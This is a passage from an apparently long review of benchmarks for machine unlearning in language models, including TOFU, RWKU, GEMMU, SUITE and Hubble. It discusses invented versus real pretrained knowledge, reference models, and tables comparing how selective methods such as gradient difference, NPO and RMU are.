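|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.94 | 1.53 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Gradient difference | 1.44 | 1.55 | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| KL minimisation | 0.93 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Refusal training | 1.22 | 1.68 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| WISE | 1.45 | 1.26 | 1.48 | 1.12 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.55 | 1.20 | 1.61 | 1.01 |

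With 20 facts to remove, AlphaEdit ranked first of nine methods on pretrained knowledge and fifth on fine-tuned knowledge, and refusal training had the reverse ranks. A company that chose its method from the PISTOL results would have picked refusal training, which did worse on real facts than either editing method in the table.

Li and colleagues suggest that editing does better on pretrained knowledge because it was designed with such knowledge in mind. Their settings may also explain some of the difference. They took the learning rates for the unlearning methods from earlier work on PISTOL and left most of the editing settings at their defaults, which gave the unlearning methods an advantage on PISTOL. The tasks also differ in content as well as training stage, since PISTOL's contracts are very unlike questions about capitals and novels. The number of facts mattered about as much as the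 kind. Doubling the number on PISTOL lowered refusal training from first place to a score no better than doing nothing.

On Mistral-7B, the same method, gradient difference, scored highest on both kinds of knowledge, with 1.52 for 40 pretrained facts and 1.54 for 20 fine-tuned ones. AlphaEdit scored higher on pretrained knowledge (1.40) than on fine-tuned knowledge (1.07), but WISE scored higher on fine-tuned knowledge (1.31) than on pretrained knowledge (1.08), contrary to the claim about editing. On Llama3.1-8B, however, gradient difference left the answers to the targeted questions almost intact, with a ROUGE score of 0.97. Li and colleagues report only pretrained facts for that model in the main comparison.

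Other studies fit the view that rankings are unstable. NPO did best in Ma and colleagues' test with complete forget sets on invented authors and came last of nine methods on GEMMU's real concepts, though the models and competing methods also differed. No single experiment here shows that the training stage alone changes the ranking. But a ranking that changes with the model and the number of facts is a poor basis for choosing a method to remove knowledge about real people. Some researchers now test on more than one kind of knowledge. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), for example, uses TOFU, WMDP and examples that other researchers planted during pretraining.

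### What invented entities are good for

Sometimes the knowledge a company needs to remove does come from fine-tuning. For example, a bank might fine-tune a model on letters from its customers, and a customer might later ask the bank to delete her data. Yamashita and colleagues use this kind of case to justify their TOFU experiments, and most of the doubts about training stage don't apply to it. But TOFU only approximates such a case, because a customer's letters would not repeat her details in 20 neat questions and answers.

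Unlike the company in the earlier example, the bank can also return to the pretrained model and repeat the fine-tuning without her letters. This removes her data exactly, so an approximate method is worth using only if it saves enough time or money to justify the risk of leaving something behind. A benchmark for this task should report how much time and money retraining and unlearning each take.

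Despite their criticism, Thaker and colleagues suggest that researchers may benefit from concentrating on fine-tuned data in the style of TOFU, because retraining provides an accurate baseline. For example, in their test with two authors, the reference model's answers make it clear that a good method should forget one author and remember the other.

That failure probably carries over to real knowledge, because it depends on how a method detects a forbidden question and not on when the model learned the answer. Thaker and colleagues found a similar failure with WMDP, which tests pretrained knowledge. They took multiple-choice questions that the model should still answer and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the material to be unlearned. This change lowered the accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU by nearly 30% on college biology and by 28% across all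 MMLU subjects, while the original model's accuracy generally rose.

Knowing the training data also helps researchers catch simple mistakes. If a method leaves the probability of a memorised TOFU answer unchanged, its code may contain an error, and the researcher can find out in minutes. Similarly, Deeb and Roger could correct their birthday experiment because they had the complete list of facts.

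### Whether newer models have seen TOFU

All of this assumes that the invented authors are new to the model before fine-tuning. When Maini and colleagues released TOFU in January 2024, they wrote that its invented authors were absent from the pretraining data of "present-day LLMs". The dataset has been on the web since then, and papers reprint parts of it. For example, Thaker and colleagues print a question about the invented author Nikolai Abilov with its answer.

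*KUDA* (2026) infers that because TOFU's author profiles are synthetic, the knowledge in them is absent from pretraining, and *ICCU* (2026) makes the same assumption. This may be true of the models they use, but it doesn't follow for a model whose training data extends past TOFU's release.

Xiang and colleagues scored two later models on TOFU before any fine-tuning to check whether they had memorised the answers. Qwen2.5-7B had a ROUGE-L recall of 0.44 and Gemma2-9B had 0.37, about the same as the scores of the two models in the original study. They found no sign of memorisation but could not rule it out, because the developers have not disclosed the training data.

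This check would reveal heavy memorisation but could easily miss light memorisation. If a model that would otherwise score 0.37 had memorised 5% of the answers perfectly, its score would rise only to about 0.40, well within the differences between models that had never seen the data. A check that asked for names and dates a model could hardly guess would be more sensitive. For models with a public pretraining corpus, such as OLMo, researchers could search the corpus for the authors' names.

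If the pretraining data contained facts about TOFU's invented authors, it would undermine the comparison that makes TOFU useful. The reference model starts from the same pretrained weights as the model under test, so it would also contain some information about authors it is supposed never to have been trained on. An unlearned model could then match it closely and still retain some of the facts.

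## Tests that avoid or improve the invented entities

To build better tests, some researchers measure unlearning on real knowledge from pretraining, others teach invented facts through richer text, and others add invented facts to the pretraining data. Each approach is less convenient than TOFU in some way.

### Real people as targets

In *RWKU*, an early benchmark on real people, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) chose 200 of the most famous people, ranked by Wikipedia page views. They gave the unlearning method only the finished model and a name, usually with a brief description. As with the woman's request, there was no forget set or retain set. To run existing methods that need a forget set, they had each model write descriptions of the person and used those.

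To score the result, they wrote 13,131 test items with GPT-4, based on Wikipedia passages, and kept only those that LLaMA3 8B could already answer. The items include fill-in-the-blank sentences, ordinary questions, and questions that try to trick the model into answering, for example by using another language or telling it to play a historian. Another 11,379 items test closely related knowledge that the model should keep. After unlearning Stephen King, a model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

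The table shows ROUGE-L recall for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, as a percentage, averaged over 100 people removed one at a time:

| Method | Blanks | Questions | Trick questions | Related knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| Gradient ascent on Wikipedia text | 40.7 | 36.5 | 43.7 | 68.1 |
| Gradient ascent with LoRA | 67.0 | 53.2 | 61.8 | 85.3 |
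| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
| Refusal training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |

Refusal training appeared to work very well on ordinary questions, but the model could still fill in most of the blanks in a fill-in-the-blank test. A benchmark with only questions, like TOFU, would not have shown this.

The model's own descriptions removed the target knowledge about as well as the Wikipedia text and did less damage to related knowledge. On a second model, Phi-3 Mini, they also removed much more, lowering the overall score on the target from 51.8 to 21.6, compared with 42.2 for the Wikipedia text. Jin and colleagues suggest that an encyclopedia page contains a lot of irrelevant material, while the model's own text is closer to what it has memorized. Ma and colleagues found the opposite with invented authors, where self-generated lists did worse than the true ones. But their true list consisted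 of the test questions themselves, which a company would not have for a real person.

### Held-out questions and separate tuning

GEMMU, the image-and-text benchmark from *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. It uses pretrained knowledge and differs from earlier benchmarks in two other ways.

One change is to train the unlearning method on five examples of each concept and test on ten others, with different pictures and reworded questions. This matters more for pictures than for text, because a model might stop recognising one photograph of Tokyo Tower but still recognise another.

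The other change is to tune each method's settings separately, based on how well it does on the training examples. Many earlier benchmarks used the same settings for every method, and the choice of settings can determine which method does best. In one comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B, RMU did clearly better than KL minimisation at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ but clearly worse at $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

GEMMU tests each concept with multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and free-answer questions, each with and without a picture. The table shows the average of these six scores on the test examples, along with the published ranks, which depend on the retain average minus the forget average.

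| Method | LLaVA, forget | LLaVA, retain | Rank | Qwen3-VL, forget | Qwen3-VL, retain | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 60.6 | 56.8 | – | 73.0 | 71.5 | – |
| Gradient difference | 1.7 | 62.6 | 1 | 7.6 | 61.2 | 2 |
| SCRUB | 36.6 | 67.8 | 4 | 16.4 | 75.4 | 1 |
| Refusal training | 36.6 | 71.0 | 2 | 35.8 | 67.2 | 3 |
| KL minimisation | 23.6 | 57.6 | 3 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 7 |
| RMU | 33.3 | 51.2 | 5 | 38.0 | 69.4 | 4 |
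| MANU | 42.0 | 46.2 | 6 | 33.8 | 55.4 | 5 |
| LLMU | 38.9 | 40.5 | 7 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 6 |
| Gradient ascent | 36.2 | 36.3 | 8 | 36.5 | 35.9 | 8 |
| NPO | 44.1 | 44.0 | 9 | 35.7 | 34.5 | 9 |

SCRUB trains the model to differ from the original on the forget set and match it on the retain set. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on unrelated replies. MANU prunes neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

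Gradient ascent and NPO damaged both kinds of knowledge equally. Gradient difference was much more selective, but its result doesn't look like ignorance. After gradient difference, LLaVA scored zero on four-option multiple-choice questions without pictures, where random guessing would get about a quarter right.

Several methods also raised the retain score above its starting level. For example, after refusal training, LLaVA's score on fill-in-the-blank questions about pictures of retained concepts rose from 40 to 88. These methods train on retain examples that cover the same facts as the test, with different wording and pictures. The retain score therefore reflects both knowledge the model kept and knowledge reinforced by this training, and it doesn't measure knowledge of concepts outside the retain set.

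Asking about a concept with and without a picture shows what an unlearning method removed. After RMU, Qwen3-VL got only 2.5% of the multiple-choice questions right when it had to recognise the concept in a picture, but 83.9% when the question named the concept. RMU had stopped the model from linking the picture to the name but had not removed the facts.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* notes that MANU beat gradient difference on MLLMU, which uses fictional people, but lost to it on GEMMU. The reversal could come from GEMMU's use of real knowledge, the held-out examples, or the separate tuning. GEMMU also contains two sets of invented concepts, used for its forgetting curves. Ranking all nine methods on those sets, with settings tuned for them, would show how much of the reversal comes from the source of the knowledge.

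On Qwen3-VL, six of the eight methods with a learning rate did best at the highest rate tried, so a higher rate might have worked better. KL minimisation, one of the six, barely changed the model, so its seventh place may reflect the range of settings tried more than the method.

### Approaching a fact from several directions

A question can also be too easy to dodge. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built a benchmark called SUITE around four real topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts, and each fact has three kinds of question. For the time of the Challenger's break-up, they are:

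- direct: how many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?
- reverse: which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?
- indirect: how many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur?

The indirect question requires multi-hop reasoning because the model must first work out which disaster it refers to. Unlearning methods may train on direct and reverse questions, but never on indirect ones. Each question comes in 15 rewordings, and a fact counts as forgotten only if the model answers none of its questions correctly.

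SUITE's retain questions fall into 16 tiers of increasing distance from the topic, beginning with other facts about the Challenger, such as the year of its first flight. Others have only their form in common with a forget question (how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres) or only a word (the depth of the Challenger Deep). The five most distant tiers appear only in the test.

Peleg and colleagues compared this with a narrower version that has only direct forget questions and some of the retain tiers. They used each version to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget the Challenger disaster. The table gives the percentage of targeted facts the model still revealed, and its accuracy on SUITE's retain questions.

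| Method | Narrow training: revealed, direct questions | Narrow training: revealed, any question | Full training: revealed, any question | Narrow training: retain accuracy | Full training: retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92 | 100 | 100 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 16 | 4 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 12 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 100 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
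| JensUn | 0 | 12 | 0 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

JensUn trains the model to refuse on the forget set while keeping its outputs on the retain set close to the original ones. JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' improved version.

With narrow training, RMU seems to have removed 24 of the 25 facts if the tester asks only direct questions, but none if the tester asks every question. Fuller training data reduced what NPO revealed from nearly everything to 12%. Some of the failures in earlier benchmarks may therefore come from the forget and retain sets that testers supplied.

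These lessons also apply to invented knowledge. Testers could write reverse questions for TOFU in an afternoon. Indirect questions are harder to write because they must reach the target through another fact, and little else in the model is connected to TOFU's invented authors.

When Peleg and colleagues unlearned all four topics one after another with JensUn++, at least one standard question could still recover 3% of the facts, and retain accuracy fell only from 53.2% to 51.6%. Types of trick questions not used in training raised the share of recoverable facts by at most two percentage points for any method. These results are much better than most results so far on pretrained knowledge. However, Peleg and colleagues tuned the settings on Challenger, one of the four topics, and JensUn++ teaches the model to refuse, which can hide a fact without removing it.

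They did check whether facts came back after further training, and JensUn++ again did best when all four topics had been removed together. But they retrained on the retain set, while Deeb and Roger retrained on some of the removed facts and tested the others. Deeb and Roger's method is a more direct attempt to undo the unlearning, and it doesn't require a reference model. It would be hard to use within a single SUITE topic, because facts about the same event give clues to one another, but a tester could retrain on three of the topics and test the fourth.

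### What testers can't know about real knowledge

All three benchmarks test knowledge that the model learned in pretraining and that is connected to other things it knows. But testers no longer have a reference model, because building one would require finding every passage that taught the model a given fact. Jin and colleagues compare that search to looking for a needle in a haystack.

This leaves many scores without a target. After NPO, LLaMA3's ROUGE on questions about the removed celebrities was 21.0. The answers of a model that had never read about them would still share some words with the true answers, as happened in the TOFU experiments, but nobody knows how many. If such a model scored 20, NPO's score would be nearly perfect.

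RWKU has the same problem with a test based on the model's probabilities. The test compares the model's loss on passages about the removed person with its loss on unrelated passages, where a higher loss means the passage is less familiar. Before unlearning, the two losses were 227 and 230. Gradient ascent on the model's own descriptions of the person raised them to 259 and 231, while gradient ascent on Wikipedia text raised them to 1,641 and 766. The loss of 1,641 is much further from the original model's, but it could also be far above the loss of a model that had never read about the person.

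SUITE's strict rule also needs a baseline. Suppose a model that doesn't know a fact guesses it correctly 2% of the time, with independent guesses. Over the 45 rewordings of the three questions, it has a $1 - 0.98^{45}$, or 60%, chance of being right at least once. This overstates the problem, because real guesses are not independent and most answers are harder to guess. But some answers are easy to guess, such as the name of a space shuttle, since few have flown. The rule also favours a model that refuses every question over one that doesn't know the fact but tries to answer, because only the second can guess correctly by luck.

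The target set is also incomplete. RWKU tests facts that GPT-4 extracted from Wikipedia and LLaMA3 could recall, and SUITE tests 25 chosen facts per topic. Because several models must be able to recall a lot about each target, these tests still leave out obscure people, such as the woman with one Wikipedia article.

### Richer text about invented people

The opposite approach keeps the invented people and makes the text about them more natural. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) varied the wording and arrangement of the training text while keeping the facts the same. They fine-tuned all the model's weights on TOFU and on a set of 862 facts about 100 invented people, such as who someone's father is.

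They unlearned with gradient ascent and with a task vector, an older form of Rezaei and colleagues' method that computes the change to subtract using the finished model instead of a checkpoint. Both methods used new wordings of the facts, and they varied the strength of each to see how retention fell as forgetting increased.

Let $u$ be the model's score on the target facts and $r(u)$ its score on the facts to keep, each divided by its value before unlearning. The measure is the area under the curve:

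$$A = \int_0^1 r(u)\,du$$

If unlearning harms nothing else, $r(u) = 1$ throughout and $A = 1$. If both scores fall at the same rate, $r(u) = u$ and $A = 0.5$, which means the method isn't selective. An area of 0.64 is only modestly better than 0.5. It could mean that halving the score on the target facts also lowers the score on everything else by about a third.

The earlier version of the paper, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), gives detailed figures. These are the areas for the 862 facts when the forget set contained several new wordings of each target fact:

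| Training text | Llama2-7B, gradient ascent | Llama2-7B, task vector | Gemma2-2B, gradient ascent | Gemma2-2B, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence per fact | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Three paraphrases per fact | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Paragraphs that interweave facts | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Paragraphs with a sentence for each fact | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Interwoven paragraphs, whole people removed | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

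Paraphrasing everything helped a little. It made unlearning at least as selective in 19 of 24 comparisons across all the models, datasets and forget sets in that version. It also taught the facts better. After training on paraphrases, Llama2-7B gave the correct completion of an unseen sentence an average probability of 0.68, compared with 0.47 after training on single sentences.

In the later version, unlearning became harder when only the facts to be removed had three paraphrases, and easier when only the facts to be kept had them. Some of this may be due to repetition, since the model saw three texts about each paraphrased fact instead of one. Either way, the difficulty depended on how thoroughly the model had learned the facts to be removed compared with everything else. If this also holds in pretraining, facts about an obscure person, surrounded by well-documented ones, may be easier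 to remove cleanly than facts about a celebrity.

The arrangement of the text mattered more than paraphrasing. When each paragraph interwove several facts about a person and the researchers tried to remove only some of them, gradient ascent lost all selectivity on both models. Giving each fact its own sentence restored most of the selectivity, and removing everything about a person at once restored some. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model learns facts from the same passage together, which makes them hard to separate later.

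TOFU arranges its facts in one of the easiest ways for unlearning, because each fact has its own question-answer pair and the forget set contains everything about an author. A web page about the woman would probably mix her details with facts about her employer or her town, which the model should keep. TOFU may therefore make unlearning look more selective than it would be for her, even apart from the difference in training stage. Testers can easily fix the arrangement by rewriting the training text.

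Researchers could go further and teach a model about each invented person through thousands of documents of different kinds, as Slocum and colleagues did with false facts. The resulting knowledge would probably be closer to pretrained knowledge than what a model learns from TOFU's answers, at least before anyone tries to unlearn it.

At Slocum and colleagues' rate of 40,000 documents per fact, TOFU's 4,000 question-answer pairs would need 160 million documents. A smaller test would be more practical, with 20 people and documents that each cover many facts about one person.

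Such documents could also make the target set harder to define. A language model asked to write thousands of articles about an invented novelist will probably add details that nobody planned, such as a quarrel with a publisher. The testers could search every document for these details, but they would no longer have a short list of everything the model was taught. The reference model would still be feasible to train, but the knowledge would still come from fine-tuning.

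### Invented people in the pretraining data

To test unlearning on a known set of facts that a model learned during pretraining, researchers have to put the invented people into the pretraining corpus. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble* with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, each trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English web text. For each combination of model size and token count, they trained a standard model on the plain corpus and another on the same corpus with planted texts. They released all eight main models and the data.

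The planted texts include biographies of made-up people, written from templates with nine details each, such as a name, a nationality and a birthday. Wei and colleagues also planted real court cases, book passages and test questions. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and inserted each copy between two ordinary documents. To keep the counts accurate, they first deleted 7,540 documents that matched a planted text. The copies total about 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

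This design provides two baselines for unlearning. The first is the standard model, which was trained without any of the planted people and so shows how a model behaves without that knowledge. But it was also trained without the template, and a statistical test like forget quality might detect the difference in style, as it probably did with the original Llama in the TOFU experiments. The second baseline is the score of the model with planted texts on the biographies with zero copies. These follow the same template, so the model has learned their style but not their details. A tester can record this score before unlearning and use it as the target.

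Because the number of copies is random, testers can also compare people who differ only in how often they appeared. Wei and colleagues present Hubble as a testbed for unlearning partly for this reason and partly because removing one biography while keeping the others demands precision. Another set of their models, trained on paraphrases of the planted texts, could be used to test whether Wu and colleagues' findings hold in pretraining.

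Another six models, each with 1 billion parameters, received the planted texts at different phases of pretraining. Wei and colleagues found that a model can forget texts it saw early if it doesn't see them again. Memorisation also depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, so a password that appears once is easier to recall from a model trained on the smaller corpus. A biography with one copy among 500 billion tokens is the closest match to the woman's page, but the model may not have learned it well enough to test its removal. The model is more likely to have learned a biography with 256 copies well enough for that test, but such a biography is less like her page.

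Hubble could also supply the missing comparison in the crossed design. A tester could fine-tune the standard model on the planted biographies until it knew them as well as the model that learned them in pretraining. Removing the biographies from both models would then isolate the effect of the training stage. At the 1-billion-parameter size, Wei and colleagues provide a model whose only planted texts are the biographies and other privacy material, so the two models would differ in little else. The six timing models could show whether knowledge gradually becomes harder to remove as later training builds on it.

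Such a test would still leave out some of what makes knowledge about real people hard to remove. The details in the template biographies are mostly random, so they have few connections to anything else. The Hubble models are also small by commercial standards, and Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest of them.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation that pretraining requires. Fine-tuning on TOFU takes five passes over 4,000 question-answer pairs, or about 2 million tokens if we assume 100 tokens per pair. The smaller Hubble corpus has 50,000 times as many tokens, and training an 8-billion-parameter model on the larger corpus takes roughly 40 times as much computation as training a 1-billion-parameter model on the smaller one. Anyone can now reuse the released models with little computation beyond the unlearning itself, but a tester who wants invented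 people with more detailed biographies has to repeat the pretraining.

| Approach | Known target set | Reference model | Realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pretrained knowledge (RWKU, GEMMU, SUITE) | No, only the facts that testers thought to ask about | None | Right training stage and natural connections, but mostly well-known targets | Low, apart from writing and checking questions |
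| Invented facts in richer fine-tuning text | Yes, though less certain when a language model writes many documents | Yes, by repeating the fine-tuning without the targets | More natural wording, but the wrong training stage | Low for paraphrases, high for thousands of documents per person |
| Invented facts planted in pretraining (Hubble) | Yes, for the planted texts | Yes, a matching model without any planted texts | Right training stage, but template text, few connections and fairly small models | Very high to create, low to reuse |
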